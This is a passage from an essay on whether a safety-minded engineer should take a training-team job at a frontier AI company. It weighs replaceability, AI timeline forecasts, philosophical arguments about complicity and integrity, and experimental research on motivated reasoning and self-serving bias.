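The limit on the company's hiring matters more. If it has a fixed number of posts and plenty of good applicants, Hanna takes a place that someone else would have filled. If it hires everyone who is good enough, the next-best applicant gets in either way, and Hanna's refusal leaves the company one engineer short, so nearly all of her work is extra. Thousands of applications don't show that she is easy to replace, because most applicants may not be good enough.

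High pay suggests that good people are scarce, but it also attracts candidates. MacAskill says that controversial jobs often have to pay more because fewer people want them, but that more people still want the lucrative ones than can get them. Hanna can learn more by asking the hiring manager what the team would do if she said no, as 80,000 Hours suggests. A manager trying to recruit her may exaggerate, but an answer like "we'd leave it open until spring" would be better evidence than her own guess.

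Hanna also needs to ask where the runner-up would go. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) criticises comparing a person with just one replacement, because each replacement leaves a gap that someone else fills. If Hanna takes the job, the industry may still gain an engineer if the runner-up joins a rival AI company, but not if the runner-up goes back to a payments firm.

Economists can avoid following the whole chain. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many jobs of a given type are added, on average, when one more person looks for one. In the textbook model of supply and demand, the extra worker pushes pay down slightly. Employers then hire a few more people, and some existing workers leave. The share of a job that is added is the responsiveness of demand to pay, divided by the responsiveness of demand plus that of supply. If the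 companies' hiring is twice as responsive as the supply of engineers, the share is 2 / (2 + 1), or about 0.67, which brings Hanna's total to zero. Supply is probably not very responsive in the short run, because it takes years to learn to run such large clusters, so the true share could easily be higher. The model isn't a perfect fit, since companies also ration jobs through interviews.

The same discount would apply if the company had offered Hanna the safety job she wanted. Suppose a year of that work did four units of good. Three years would do 12 units, but if only 0.3 of that depended on her, she would add 3.6. Chughtai points out that far more people want these safety jobs than can get them, which suggests that the discount could be large.

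She also didn't discount the last two parts of her sum, though the nonprofit and her later employer could each hire someone else. If she multiplies those parts by 0.3 too, the total is 0.3 × (−6 + 7 − 3) = −0.6. Without any discount the total is −2, and an equal discount on every part brings it closer to zero but can't change its sign. So her +2.2 depends on the assumption that she is much easier to replace when she does harm than when she does good.

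That could be true, because the nonprofit pays a third as much and may have trouble finding anyone with her experience, while the company can raise its offer until somebody accepts. But she needs a reason like this for each discount, and so does someone who refuses the job.

### How much time is left

The value of career capital depends on when AI becomes so powerful that what one person knows no longer matters much. Hanna would leave the training team around the start of 2030. Her sum is negative if she thinks there is less than about a 48% chance that she could still do useful safety work then.

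Lifland and colleagues think AI may well outdo top experts before 2028, so they would presumably consider that chance low. If Hanna uses 0.15, her total is −3.3. Someone who expects developers to slow down deliberately could accept Lifland and colleagues' reasoning and still use a higher number.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) suggests later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median date among superforecasters, people with very good records at forecasting, was 2047. The survey set a high bar for AGI, which had to do at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a strong professional, at no more than five times the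 cost. Hanna could reasonably read this as a 0.9 chance that there will still be time in 2030, which makes her total +4.2.

The relevant forecasts can also change quickly. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines "haven't changed much". Then METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

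Some people think this was an overreaction. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that evidence about automating AI research can't show that AI will soon master other work, where good training data may be harder to collect. He also suspects that estimates based on Anthropic researchers' own reports overstated how much AI was helping them. One such estimate assumed that AI made them seven times faster. If so, the company should have preferred to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about similar trade-offs, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

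The longer forecasts have a worse recent record, though. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and that experts had underestimated it too. In the institute's spring survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time, as measured by METR. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at just over three hours. This is a good reason to give 2050 less weight, but it doesn't show that 2027 is right. Most forecasters, including Todd, had also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far.

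Short forecasts affect the rest of the sum too. If the next two or three years matter most, safety work done in those years is worth more, because the people doing it are already in place when important decisions are made. Acceleration in those years may also do more harm. Suppose Hanna uses 0.15 for the chance that there is still time and doubles the value of everything done before 2030. The harm becomes −3.6 and the later gain 1.5. The nonprofit work, which is subtracted, becomes 6, so her total is −8.1. The same forecast would strengthen the case for starting in a safety role now, at the company or elsewhere.

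So Hanna can't use both forecasts at once. If she argues that she must join now because the crucial years have started, she can't also count ten years of better safety work afterwards. The mistake would be easy to make, because each claim sounds reasonable and she might make them in different conversations.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at a little under half. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, and also bad if it fails when things take longer and has no fallback. Hanna's plan does badly on the first count. The nonprofit job does better on both, because she would do useful work straight away and could carry on if AI took longer.

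### Getting the answer one wants

Hanna can look into some of these numbers by asking how long similar posts have stayed open and how many people have moved from the training team to safety. There are also some data on where former employees go. But nobody can measure how much harm a year of one engineer's work does by bringing AI closer, or how much good she would do in 2033. She has to rely on judgement for those, and it may be biased because she already prefers one answer.

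The good a job does is often easier to picture than the harm. The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good, maybe you shouldn’t work*, a reply to MacAskill from an Oxford ethics institute, points out that someone on Wall Street can roughly calculate how many lives their donations save, but can hardly estimate the harm their work does. They also feel wholly responsible for the good, while they share responsibility for the harm with everyone else in the business. Hanna can likewise imagine the safety team she might lead, but she would share responsibility for speeding up AI with thousands of colleagues, and any harm would be spread across everyone alive when the AI arrives.

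Small errors in Hanna's estimates can change the answer. Suppose the best possible estimates were a yearly effect of −2, a share of 0.4, a later gain of 20, a 0.45 chance of moving, a 0.6 chance that there is still time, and an alternative worth 3. The total would be zero. If Hanna shifted each of the six by 10% in favour of the job, for example by making the chance of moving 0.495 instead of 0.45, she would get +2.5, and none of the shifts would stand out. Someone who wanted to refuse could shift all six by 10% the other way and get −2.3.

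Both could do this without meaning to, just by rechecking the totals they disliked more carefully than the ones they liked.

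## Moral objections that do not depend on the sum

Since Hanna can get almost any total she wants, she may prefer a reason that doesn't depend on the total. Many people who refuse these jobs believe it is wrong to help build something this dangerous, even if someone else would do it anyway. Philosophers debated a very similar job offer half a century ago.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the case of George in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering for it. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes them. The older man isn't keen on them either, but points out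 that the laboratory's work will continue without George. If George refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster.

A utilitarian, who judges acts only by how much well-being they produce overall, would say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thinks this answer is wrong. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that utilitarians leave this out because they see no basic difference between George doing the research and George failing to stop his rival from doing it.

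Williams connects this to integrity. People can easily give up some of their aims when pursuing them would burden others too much. But some aims are commitments, which a person takes seriously as part of what their life is about. If George has to abandon his opposition to these weapons because of what a rival would do, his decision depends on the rival's aims and hardly at all on his own convictions. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal sense".

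Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one of them himself, and Williams thinks utilitarians are probably right that he should. Philosophers still disagree about exactly what the integrity objection is, and utilitarians can answer some versions of it fairly easily.

Some utilitarians would try to justify George's refusal by pointing to the job's effects on his character or the example he would set. Williams thought such effects were usually very uncertain, and that some were so implausible that nobody would accept them if they didn't support the conventional choice. People who refuse AI jobs can make the same mistake, for example by exaggerating how much one engineer's refusal would embarrass the company.

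Hanna has less excuse than George for taking the job, because she isn't desperate and has another offer. But she may not share his objection. George opposed the weapons themselves, while Hanna applied to the company and wants powerful AI to go well. If that is her deepest commitment, working there could be a way to act on it. Williams's argument is more useful to an engineer who has long believed that nobody should build these systems yet, because that engineer can refuse without making a forecast.

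### "If I don't, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) begins with a scientist in much the same position as George. Glover noticed that "someone else will do it" could excuse almost anything, since a brutal government can always find another torturer. But he thought anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences would find the argument very hard to refute.

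Glover first dealt with a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry, though no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them. Glover concluded that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, however small.

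This seems right for acceleration. If 5,000 people together bring powerful AI a year closer, an equal share is only about an hour and three-quarters, but everyone alive has that much less time to prepare.

Dividing the harm doesn't help if another bandit is waiting to take Hanna's place, so Glover also considered several replies to the claim that her choice makes no difference. One is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. He agreed with the philosopher David Lyons that the answer depends on how one describes "the same". It would be terrible if every biologist worked on weapons, but if biologists did so only when an equally good rival would otherwise take the job, the result would be no worse than if they refused.

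Another reply is that it is unfair to leave the effort to others. Glover accepted this about pushing a car uphill, where anyone who stops makes it harder for the rest, but not about skipping a vote that one's party will win anyway, since nobody else has to do more. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a page of ethics course notes, objects that people who care about fairness think unfairness matters even when it burdens nobody. This objection would apply most directly to Hanna if other engineers had agreed to refuse such jobs and the company was offering her more money as a result.

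Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job on grounds of conscience will probably look for something useful to do, while the rival, if rejected, may not. A principled refusal can also make colleagues think less of the work, and Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Someone who takes the job can still campaign against the work, but will look like a hypocrite. Glover also warned against taking the job and working as slowly as possible, because someone who is dishonest at work may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

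Small effects can also grow. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too, and refusals might spread in a similar way. But it is hard to predict when this will happen, so someone who wants to refuse can always hope that their own refusal will start it.

Glover thought we should accept the argument where the side effects are too weak. For example, he thought an obscure scientist with a large family to support and almost no chance of finding other work might be right to take the weapons job. That is very close to George's case, so Glover and Williams really disagree. Glover thought that people who insist on keeping their own hands clean often leave others to suffer for it, and that we can admire them while thinking they chose wrongly.

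They might disagree less about Hanna, who already has a useful job to go to. But her refusal would influence her colleagues only if she told them why she refused.

### Degrees of complicity

A person is complicit when they contribute to a wrong that someone else commits. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a group's wrongdoing are accountable for what the group does, even if their own part made no difference. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how close the contribution is to the harm, how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose, and how essential the contribution is.

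If racing to build more powerful AI is wrong, Hanna's work would be very close to that wrong, because the company can't produce a model unless its training runs finish. She would also share the company's immediate purpose every day, even if she privately hoped it would slow down. The company needs somebody to do the work, but she isn't essential because it could hire someone else.

How close someone is to the work of building AI is a poor guide to how much harm they do. A recruiter who persuades ten engineers to join an AI company, when they would otherwise have stayed at payments firms, may speed up AI more than any one of them. Yet most people would think the recruiter is less to blame, because the recruiter is further from the work and affects AI only through other people's free choices.

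A safety researcher who wants to reduce the danger, and whose work does only that, is hardly complicit. But if the company won't release a model until the safety team approves it, the team's approval makes the release possible. A researcher who can refuse approval and delay the release is then in a much better moral position than one whose report the company will publish and ignore. Hanna's nonprofit has a milder version of the same problem, because companies could use its test results to reassure customers.

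None of this shows that the company is doing anything wrong. Someone who thinks a careful company makes the world safer will think its engineers are contributing to something good.

### A default against harmful jobs

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* combines several of these objections in practical advice. It says that every career does some harm. For example, a doctor will sooner or later make a serious mistake, but this doesn't make it wrong to become a doctor. The article advises people, by default, not to take a job that directly causes significant harm, even if they expect to do more good overall.

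It gives five reasons. Harmful work may violate people's rights. It may also do less obvious harm, such as damaging the worker's character or the reputation of a cause they belong to. The benefits are probably smaller than they look, because people are prone to overconfidence and self-delusion. 80,000 Hours urges special caution when someone stands to gain money, status or influence. Nobody can be certain that only consequences matter. Finally, there is often a similar job that is harmless and almost as good.

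Hidden harms, exaggerated benefits and better alternatives are reasons to correct the sum. Only rights and moral uncertainty would still count against the job if Hanna's numbers were correct. On moral uncertainty, 80,000 Hours cites a survey of 931 philosophers in which just under 24% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter. That is a good reason for Hanna to take other views seriously, but it doesn't show which of them is right or whether they would forbid this job. Rights are also hard to apply here. Everyone who drives puts strangers at some risk without violating their rights, and it isn't obvious how much one engineer may contribute to a much larger risk.

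80,000 Hours allows exceptions. In an emergency, it may be permissible to do serious harm if the benefits are about 100 times larger, though people might set the figure anywhere from 10 to 1,000 depending on their moral views. Its example is again Schindler, who used the money from his factories to protect 1,200 Jewish workers. If the harm is only a side effect, benefits of two to five times the harm may be enough. But when the benefits are less than 100 times the harm, 80,000 Hours also asks whether the people made worse off have consented, and whether anyone is exploited or treated unjustly.

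In Hanna's original sum, her later work was worth 4 units more than the nonprofit job and the harm was 1.8 units, so the benefit was about 2.2 times the harm. That is far below 100 times, so she would need the harm to count as a side effect. It probably does, because she could learn just as much if her work had no effect on when powerful AI arrived. Someone who joins a careful company to help it win the race can't make this argument as easily, because that plan depends on building powerful AI quickly.

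Hanna does worse on the consent test. Most of the people she would put at risk have never heard of the company, let alone agreed to the risk. 80,000 Hours says that failing any of these tests usually means it is best not to take the job, though it depends on the situation. So by its procedure, she should probably refuse.

It is more open to people who join a harmful industry to improve it, such as someone who works on a factory farm for a year to publicise the conditions. It still recommends caution and outside advice, and says such a plan is easier to defend if the job doesn't involve harming the animals directly. By that standard, a safety job at an AI company would be easier to defend than Hanna's.

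### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, now advises people to assume they are choosing on behalf of many others (*What just happened?*, 2026). He thinks it is a mistake to treat the choice as affecting one job, as Hanna has done so far. He says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

Some of Ngo's reasons are about influence. People copy each other, and each choice helps set the norms of a field. Underestimating one's influence is also worse than overestimating it, because someone who underestimates it is making a more important choice than they realize. Someone who is right about AI risk may be right about other things too, so their work could be unusually valuable. Ngo also appeals to the Kantian idea that we should act only in ways we could want everyone to act.

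His remaining reason is that similar people tend to make similar decisions. Suppose 300 engineers as worried as Hanna get offers like hers this year. An argument that persuades her will probably persuade most of them. Her decision doesn't cause theirs, but some decision theorists think she should still choose as if deciding for all of them. This casts doubt on her discount for replaceability, because the runner-up may be one of the 300 and have just as much reason to refuse.

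Ngo compares people who expect to do good at the margin to an investor who thinks the stock market is a bubble but plans to buy now and sell before it bursts. Other investors have the same plan, so it is very hard to know when to sell, and they all make the bubble bigger in the meantime. Hanna's plan to move to safety before it is too late is similar, because engineers at every other company could be planning the same thing.

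If all 300 refused every job, the companies would hire people who worry less. A better policy might be to accept safety jobs and refuse jobs like Hanna's. Lyons's point about descriptions applies here too. "Engineers who will later move to safety should join" sounds like a good policy, but nearly all 300 could believe it applied to them.

The argument has a good reply when someone uses it to tell a whole company to stop. The companies seem to be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each has a reason to race although all would be better off if they stopped together, so a careful company might think it should stop, as it wants the others to. But some current and potential rivals appear determined to build the technology whatever anyone else does. Their choices aren't suitably correlated with the careful company's, so it can't decide for them by stopping. However, every company has an interest in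 describing its rivals as determined to build the technology regardless.

The reply helps Hanna less, because she resembles the other worried engineers much more than a careful company resembles a reckless one. It does show that she can't choose for engineers who aren't worried, so she has to make another forecast, this time of what would happen if the worried engineers refused and everyone else carried on.

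### What firm rules save and what they cost

Ngo would rather people applied his principle too widely than too narrowly, even if that loses some value. 80,000 Hours also thinks it is generally better to follow simple rules and avoid anything that seems seriously wrong by common sense. Whether such rules do more good than harm depends on how badly people judge their own cases.

Suppose 100 people have offers like Hanna's. If they took the job, 20 of them would each do 5 units of good, and the other 80 would each do 2 units of harm. If everyone decides for themselves, and all 20 accept along with 60 of the 80, the total is 100 − 120 = −20. A rule that made everyone refuse would prevent that loss. But if only 30 of the 80 fool themselves into accepting, the total is 100 − 60 = +40, and the same rule would prevent that gain. The rule breaks even when 50 of the 80 fool themselves. It looks much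 worse if one of the 20 is a Schindler, who would do far more good than the others.

People who follow such rules can suffer for it. A researcher who replied to Ngo said that in early 2023 a small group noticed several ways to make language models more capable, kept quiet, and worked on something else. The group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. The researcher also pointed out that Ngo praises Daniel Kokotajlo for standing up to OpenAI, but few people would have noticed Kokotajlo if he had never worked there. Being overlooked is a real disadvantage, although it is easy to forget the many people who joined and never spoke out.

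People can also argue their way around a rule. *Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests refusing any work that is illegal or that would be illegal if the public knew what it involved. The writer expects that an informed public would ban the creation of very powerful AI, but grants that the rule fails where any law that stopped the harmful work would also stop closely related work that does good. Hanna could easily decide that her job was such a case. She would also have to guess what an informed public would think, and she would probably guess that it would agree with her.

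The emergency exception is even easier to abuse when the possible disaster is human extinction. Hanna could meet the 100-to-1 standard by guessing that her career would lower the risk by one in a million and raise it by one in 100 million, and nobody could check either number. 80,000 Hours says that people in national security may well meet its standard if they make enough progress on AI risk. The researcher who replied to Ngo said that being clever doesn't protect people from this, because clever people just come up with smarter justifications.

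A rule would protect Hanna best if she had adopted it before she applied. Now that she has the offer, she can see whether each rule would allow her to accept it before she decides which one to adopt.

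## Experiments on how self-interest bends judgement

Hanna can't undo having received an offer. She might say this doesn't matter, because she is careful with evidence and would notice if the money were affecting her. Psychologists and economists have tested this kind of confidence for decades.

### Building a case for what one wants

Many later researchers start from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can't simply believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade an impartial observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. The bias comes in while they are building the case, when they search their memories for facts that would support the conclusion. They don't notice that the search was one-sided, and they feel they have been objective.

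Someone who wants to believe they will do well at university may remember more of their successes than their failures. Each of those memories may be accurate, but the ones they left out could have supported the opposite conclusion.

If Kunda is right, the room for bias depends more on how ambiguous the evidence is than on how foolish the person is. Hanna has seen both offers, so she couldn't persuade herself that the nonprofit pays better, but she could easily come to believe that her chance of moving to safety work is 50% when it is 30%. Being clever might even make this easier, as the researcher who replied to Ngo suspected, though Kunda's account doesn't establish that.

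Kunda also suggested that wanting a conclusion may do little more than determine which question people ask themselves. In a 1979 experiment by Mark Snyder and Nancy Cantor, people read about someone's behaviour and, days later, judged whether that person would suit a particular job. Some judged a job for an extravert and others a job for an introvert. Both groups remembered more facts that fitted the job they were judging, and thought the person better suited to it than the other group did, though they had nothing to gain either way. Hanna might likewise remember different things if she asked "Could I do good there?" than if she asked "Could I do harm there?"

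In the 1970s, critics questioned whether wishes were biasing people's judgement. They pointed out that a student who has always done well, and who blames one bad grade on a bad exam, may just be relying on experience. Kunda thought that by 1990 this could no longer explain all the evidence, but she granted that the evidence for a biased search through memory was mostly indirect and "by no means ironclad". Experimenters can avoid much of the problem the critics raised if they assign participants' stakes at random.

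### Learning one's side first

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment based on a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Participants worked in pairs, one playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew the other had too. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. If they failed, the driver had to pay what a judge had awarded, and both had to pay legal fees.

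Before bargaining, each participant guessed the judge's award, with a $1 bonus for a close guess, and wrote down what a neutral person would consider fair. Some pairs learned their sides before reading the testimony, while others learned them only after reading it and making their guesses. Of the pairs who knew their sides first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

By the time they bargained, all the participants had the same information and knew their side. They differed only in which they learned first. According to Autor's MIT lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), the hypothesis behind the design is that people find it easier to interpret information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

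Later evidence is weaker. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the experiment on computers. Pairs who knew their sides first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data leaned towards no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication a success. They also found that any effect on settlements came entirely from people giving more weight to the legal arguments that helped their own side. That fits Kunda's account well, but quoting the original 28% and 6% as typical probably overstates the bias.

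In a follow-up, *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same lawsuit to 98 MBA students, who bargained for points towards a course grade. All of them knew their sides before reading the case. In the ordinary version, 35% of pairs failed to settle, and the motorcyclists guessed, on average, that the judge would award about $22,000 more than the drivers guessed. When both sides first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, only 4% failed to settle and the gap shrank to under $5,000. With only 49 pairs, these percentages are rough. But the students already had the 27 pages of case materials, which suggests that they had been overlooking the weaknesses until they had to list them.

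In earlier work by the same team, warning participants about the bias didn't help. They expected to see it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that giving negotiators more background detail made their views of a fair outcome more biased, and that they remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side. So Hanna could read widely about AI companies and motivated reasoning and still become more one-sided.

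Hanna is closer to an adviser, who is supposed to judge for someone else's benefit, than to a bargainer, who is allowed to argue for one side. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo, Serra-Garcia and van Veldhuizen had people recommend one of two investments to a client, with a commission for recommending a particular one. They varied whether advisers learned about the commission before or after evaluating the investments. Advisers who learned about it first more often recommended the investment that paid them. Institutional Investor's *Advisor Ethics Can Resemble a House of Mirrors* put the number of participants at more than 2,000, far more than in the bargaining experiments. Gneezy and colleagues also found limits to how far advisers could deceive themselves, as Kunda would have expected.

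Hanna is like the participants who knew their side first, because she wanted the company job before she started estimating what effect it would have. Her estimates would be more reliable if she had written them down before she applied.

### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a comfortable conclusion by avoiding information that might challenge it. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave each participant a choice between receiving $6 and receiving $5. In one version, taking the $6 left a stranger with $1, and taking the $5 left the stranger with $5. When participants could see this, 74% took the $5.

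Other participants didn't know what the stranger would get. It was equally likely that the payoffs were as above or that taking the $6 was better for both people. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but about 44% didn't. Among those whose interests did conflict with the stranger's, only 37% chose the generous option.

The original sample was tiny, but this result has held up better than most. In a comment under the same title, *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) suspected that people might just be avoiding the extra click. They had students open one of two folders, so that finding out took no more effort than staying ignorant, and kept the choices anonymous even to the experimenters. Just over half of the students given the option stayed ignorant, and generosity fell from 78% to 22%, although only 27 students made the choices. In *Well Excuse Me! Replicating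 and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022) found an effect of about the original size in data from 213 people.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. It found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and that altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points compared with when people had the information. The fall in the original experiment was 37 points.

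Results also vary widely around the average. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviewed 14 published studies and found that between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant, with a median of 44%. Some Norwegian samples and some experiments with donations showed no effect. In some studies, small changes in wording or screen layout made a big difference, and nobody fully understands why. In one experiment, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose whether to know, and fewer still when they would be told unless they opted out.

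That last result is bad news for Hanna, because she will stay ignorant of most things about the company unless she tries to find out. The company won't volunteer how many people asked to move from the training team to safety and couldn't, but she could ask. She could also ask what would happen if she turned the job down. If she has spent weeks on the decision without asking, she may prefer not to know, or she may just not have thought of it. Grossman and Hua warn that inattention could account for a sizeable share of the ignorance in these experiments, and it is probably just as common among people choosing a job.

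### Uncertainty as an excuse

Hanna can't find out everything, and doubt can give her an excuse for a selfish choice just as ignorance can. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) first worked out how large a donation each participant valued as much as $10 for themselves. Suppose it was $20. She then had them value gambles such as a 95% chance that the charity would get the $20.

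Exley found that when people chose between a risky donation and a certain one, they treated the risk much as they treated risks to their own money. When the alternative was certain money for themselves, the same risk put them off more, and they valued the risky donation about 10 percentage points lower on average, as a share of the full prize. Even a 5% chance that the charity would get nothing lowered their valuation. People also became more willing to accept gambles for themselves when the alternative was a certain donation.

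Ahumada and colleagues repeated this experiment with a children's hospital in place of the Red Cross. They found the first effect again, but it was smaller, at 4.7 points, and they couldn't reproduce the second. Each study's main analysis included fewer than 60 people.

The nonprofit's work is like a risky donation, because companies might ignore its tests or its funding might run out. Hanna might worry about these risks more than about a company ignoring the safety research she plans to do in 2030, even though the research plan has more ways to fail. To check, she could ask whether the nonprofit's risks would bother her as much if it paid the same as the company.

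People also make convenient guesses about each other. Ahumada and colleagues' third replication repeated a 2015 experiment by Rafael Di Tella and others, in which one participant could take tokens from a partner, who could meanwhile make a corrupt deal at the first participant's expense. The number of tokens the first participant could take was random, so it was no evidence about the partner. Yet in the original, those who could take more were more likely to think their partner was corrupt. The replication, with 77 people in the taking role, found the same, though less clearly. It didn't find that those who could take more thought worse of participants in general.

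An engineer with a job offer has to make similar guesses. She may assume that the runner-up never thinks about safety, or that the rival company is certain to be reckless, without having met the runner-up or anyone at the rival. The failed part of the replication is a reason for caution in applying the finding to her view of the rival, since a belief about a whole company is closer to a belief about people in general than to one about a single partner.

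Ahumada and colleagues also tested whether people who made excuses in one of these settings made them in the others. Exley had reported a link between using risk as an excuse and avoiding information, but the larger study found no substantial link between any of the excuses, and if anything a slightly negative one. Perhaps people feel they can use only so many excuses in front of the same experimenter. Or perhaps making excuses isn't a stable trait, in which case Hanna can't take reassurance from having turned down a dubious bonus at the payments firm.

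### When someone else would do it

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested Hanna's argument in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023). They studied whether people were more willing to take a selfish action if another participant could take it instead. Participants were more willing, unless most people agreed that the action was immoral.

People disagree about working at a frontier AI company, so if the experiment's result applies here, the excuse should be most tempting in a case like Hanna's.

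It is hard to tell when the argument that someone else would do the same thing anyway is only an excuse, since a person who cares only about consequences could accept it sincerely. But such a person should use the argument whether or not others disapprove of the action. Bartling and Özdemir's participants used it only where doing so broke no shared norm, which suggests that many were thinking about what they could get away with, at least in their own eyes. They may instead have sincerely thought, as Williams did, that some acts were wrong regardless of who else would do them.

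In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech offered participants money in return for the killing of a mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others were in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if at least one member took the money. More people agreed to the killing in the groups, and their beliefs about whether their own choice would matter explained much of the difference. A similar experiment with charitable donations gave the same result, and the effect grew when participants repeated the experiment.

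If all eight members expect someone else to take the money, all eight may take it, each thinking they made no difference. The experiment used real mice, but it has the same structure as the example of the 300 worried engineers. It doesn't prove that anyone's belief was motivated, because in a group of eight it was reasonable to expect that somebody would take the money.

### Who takes work that others think immoral

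These experiments exposed people to temptation at random, but people choose their own jobs. Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber studied this choice in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), using surveys, laboratory experiments and labour-market records. They found that the people who least disliked doing things they considered immoral were more likely to end up in the immoral work in the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, the same people had a relative preference for jobs that others saw as immoral. Such jobs also paid more, both in the laboratory and in the labour-market records.

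For Hanna, this mostly affects how she should interpret other people's opinions. If the engineers who were troubled by the job turned it down, those who took it will be less troubled than average, even if nobody changed their mind after joining. A hundred contented employees would then be weaker evidence than they seem, and so would a large group of people who refused the job.

Schneider and colleagues' categories don't fit everyone at the company, however. Someone who takes a safety job because they fear AI may be unusually scrupulous, and their colleague on the training team may sincerely believe the company is making the world safer. Neither is necessarily less averse to acting immorally than Hanna's friends outside the company. The result is most relevant to people who think the job is wrong and are deciding whether they can live with it.

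### From ten dollars to a career

Journals have retracted several papers in the wider field of research on dishonesty. One well-known 2012 paper reported that people were more honest on forms if they signed at the top instead of the bottom. The journal retracted it in 2021 after other researchers found evidence of fabricated data. The findings on bargaining, hidden payoffs and charity don't depend on any of the retracted papers, and independent teams have replicated all three, though often with smaller effects.

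A bigger problem is that the stakes were small. In the lawsuit experiment, a $10,000 difference in the settlement was worth $1 to the participants. Most of the other experiments involved a few dollars, strangers, and an hour or less in a laboratory. Hanna's shares may be worth more than her house. She also has weeks to decide and friends who will argue with her.

Nobody knows whether higher stakes make the bias larger or smaller. A bigger reward should make someone want the conclusion more, but they also have more reason to avoid a bigger mistake. Kunda reviewed several studies in which people reasoned more carefully when they expected to defend their judgements to others, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. Sometimes this backfired, because people who thought harder also gave more weight to irrelevant details.

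Both students and professionals show the bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) recruited participants from a major accounting firm for the first experiment in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. Across the study, people's judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, so they seem to have believed what they said. Stark and Milyavsky note earlier findings that lawyers also tend to judge fairness in a self-serving way when they represent a client.

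Some evidence also comes from a survey outside the laboratory. In the 1990s, Babcock, Loewenstein and a colleague asked teachers' unions and school boards which other districts they considered comparable when negotiating pay. Both sides made self-serving choices, and these were associated with failed negotiations. The stakes were real and the negotiators had experience. But as Autor points out, this wasn't an experiment, and the negotiators could have been giving strategic answers. Experience is also unlikely to correct the bias without clear feedback. A lawyer who keeps losing may eventually blame their own predictions, but Hanna will make a choice like this only once or twice in her life, and she will never see how the alternative would have turned out.

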